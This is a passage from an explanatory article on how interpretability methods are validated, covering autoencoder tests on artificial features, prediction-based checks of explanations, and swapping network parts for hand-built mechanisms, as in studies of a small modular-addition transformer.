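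A success would be weaker evidence. Real networks may represent some information in ways that do not fit this picture, and Gupta and colleagues cite evidence of features with a circular structure. An autoencoder that recovered every artificial feature could therefore still miss or break up features of a language model. Artificial activity also doesn't come from a network, so it cannot be used to test whether a network uses a recovered feature to produce its output. That test would require a planted model with many features and several tasks, which Gupta and colleagues suggest for future work.

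### Checking explanations on the ordinary network

Lindsay argues that tests on ordinary trained networks have an advantage because people who know the right answer may steer an analysis towards it and then credit the method. In a small example of this risk, Jonas and Kording summarised the chip's activity with six components because six gave the most interpretable results. Automatic circuit discovery leaves less room for such choices, but researchers still select a threshold, an ablation and a set of inputs. Finding a mechanism nobody expected is stronger evidence of a method's power than recovering a known one.

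When a network's true mechanism is unknown, Lindsay proposes checking an explanation by testing its predictions. A researcher applies the tool, forms a hypothesis about how the network works, predicts the result of an experiment that the tool did not use, and runs it. If the prediction fails, the tool has produced a plausible but wrong explanation. Several studies of artificial networks have already found that a unit's strong preference for one kind of stimulus matters less for performance than neuroscientists had commonly assumed, and can even accompany worse performance.

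Lindner and colleagues describe a particularly demanding test of an explanation, in which a researcher replaces part of a trained network with a hand-built version of the proposed mechanism. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this with a small transformer that had learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network's performance improved when they substituted their idealised version, which is strong evidence that they had understood the part they replaced. Lindner and colleagues suggest adapting Tracr to compile these replacements.

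Researchers run these experiments on the network of interest itself, so the results don't have to carry over from a planted model. A wrong explanation can still pass if it makes the same predictions as the correct one, or if the experiments cover too few inputs. Researchers could measure this risk on planted models by proposing false explanations and counting how many pass.
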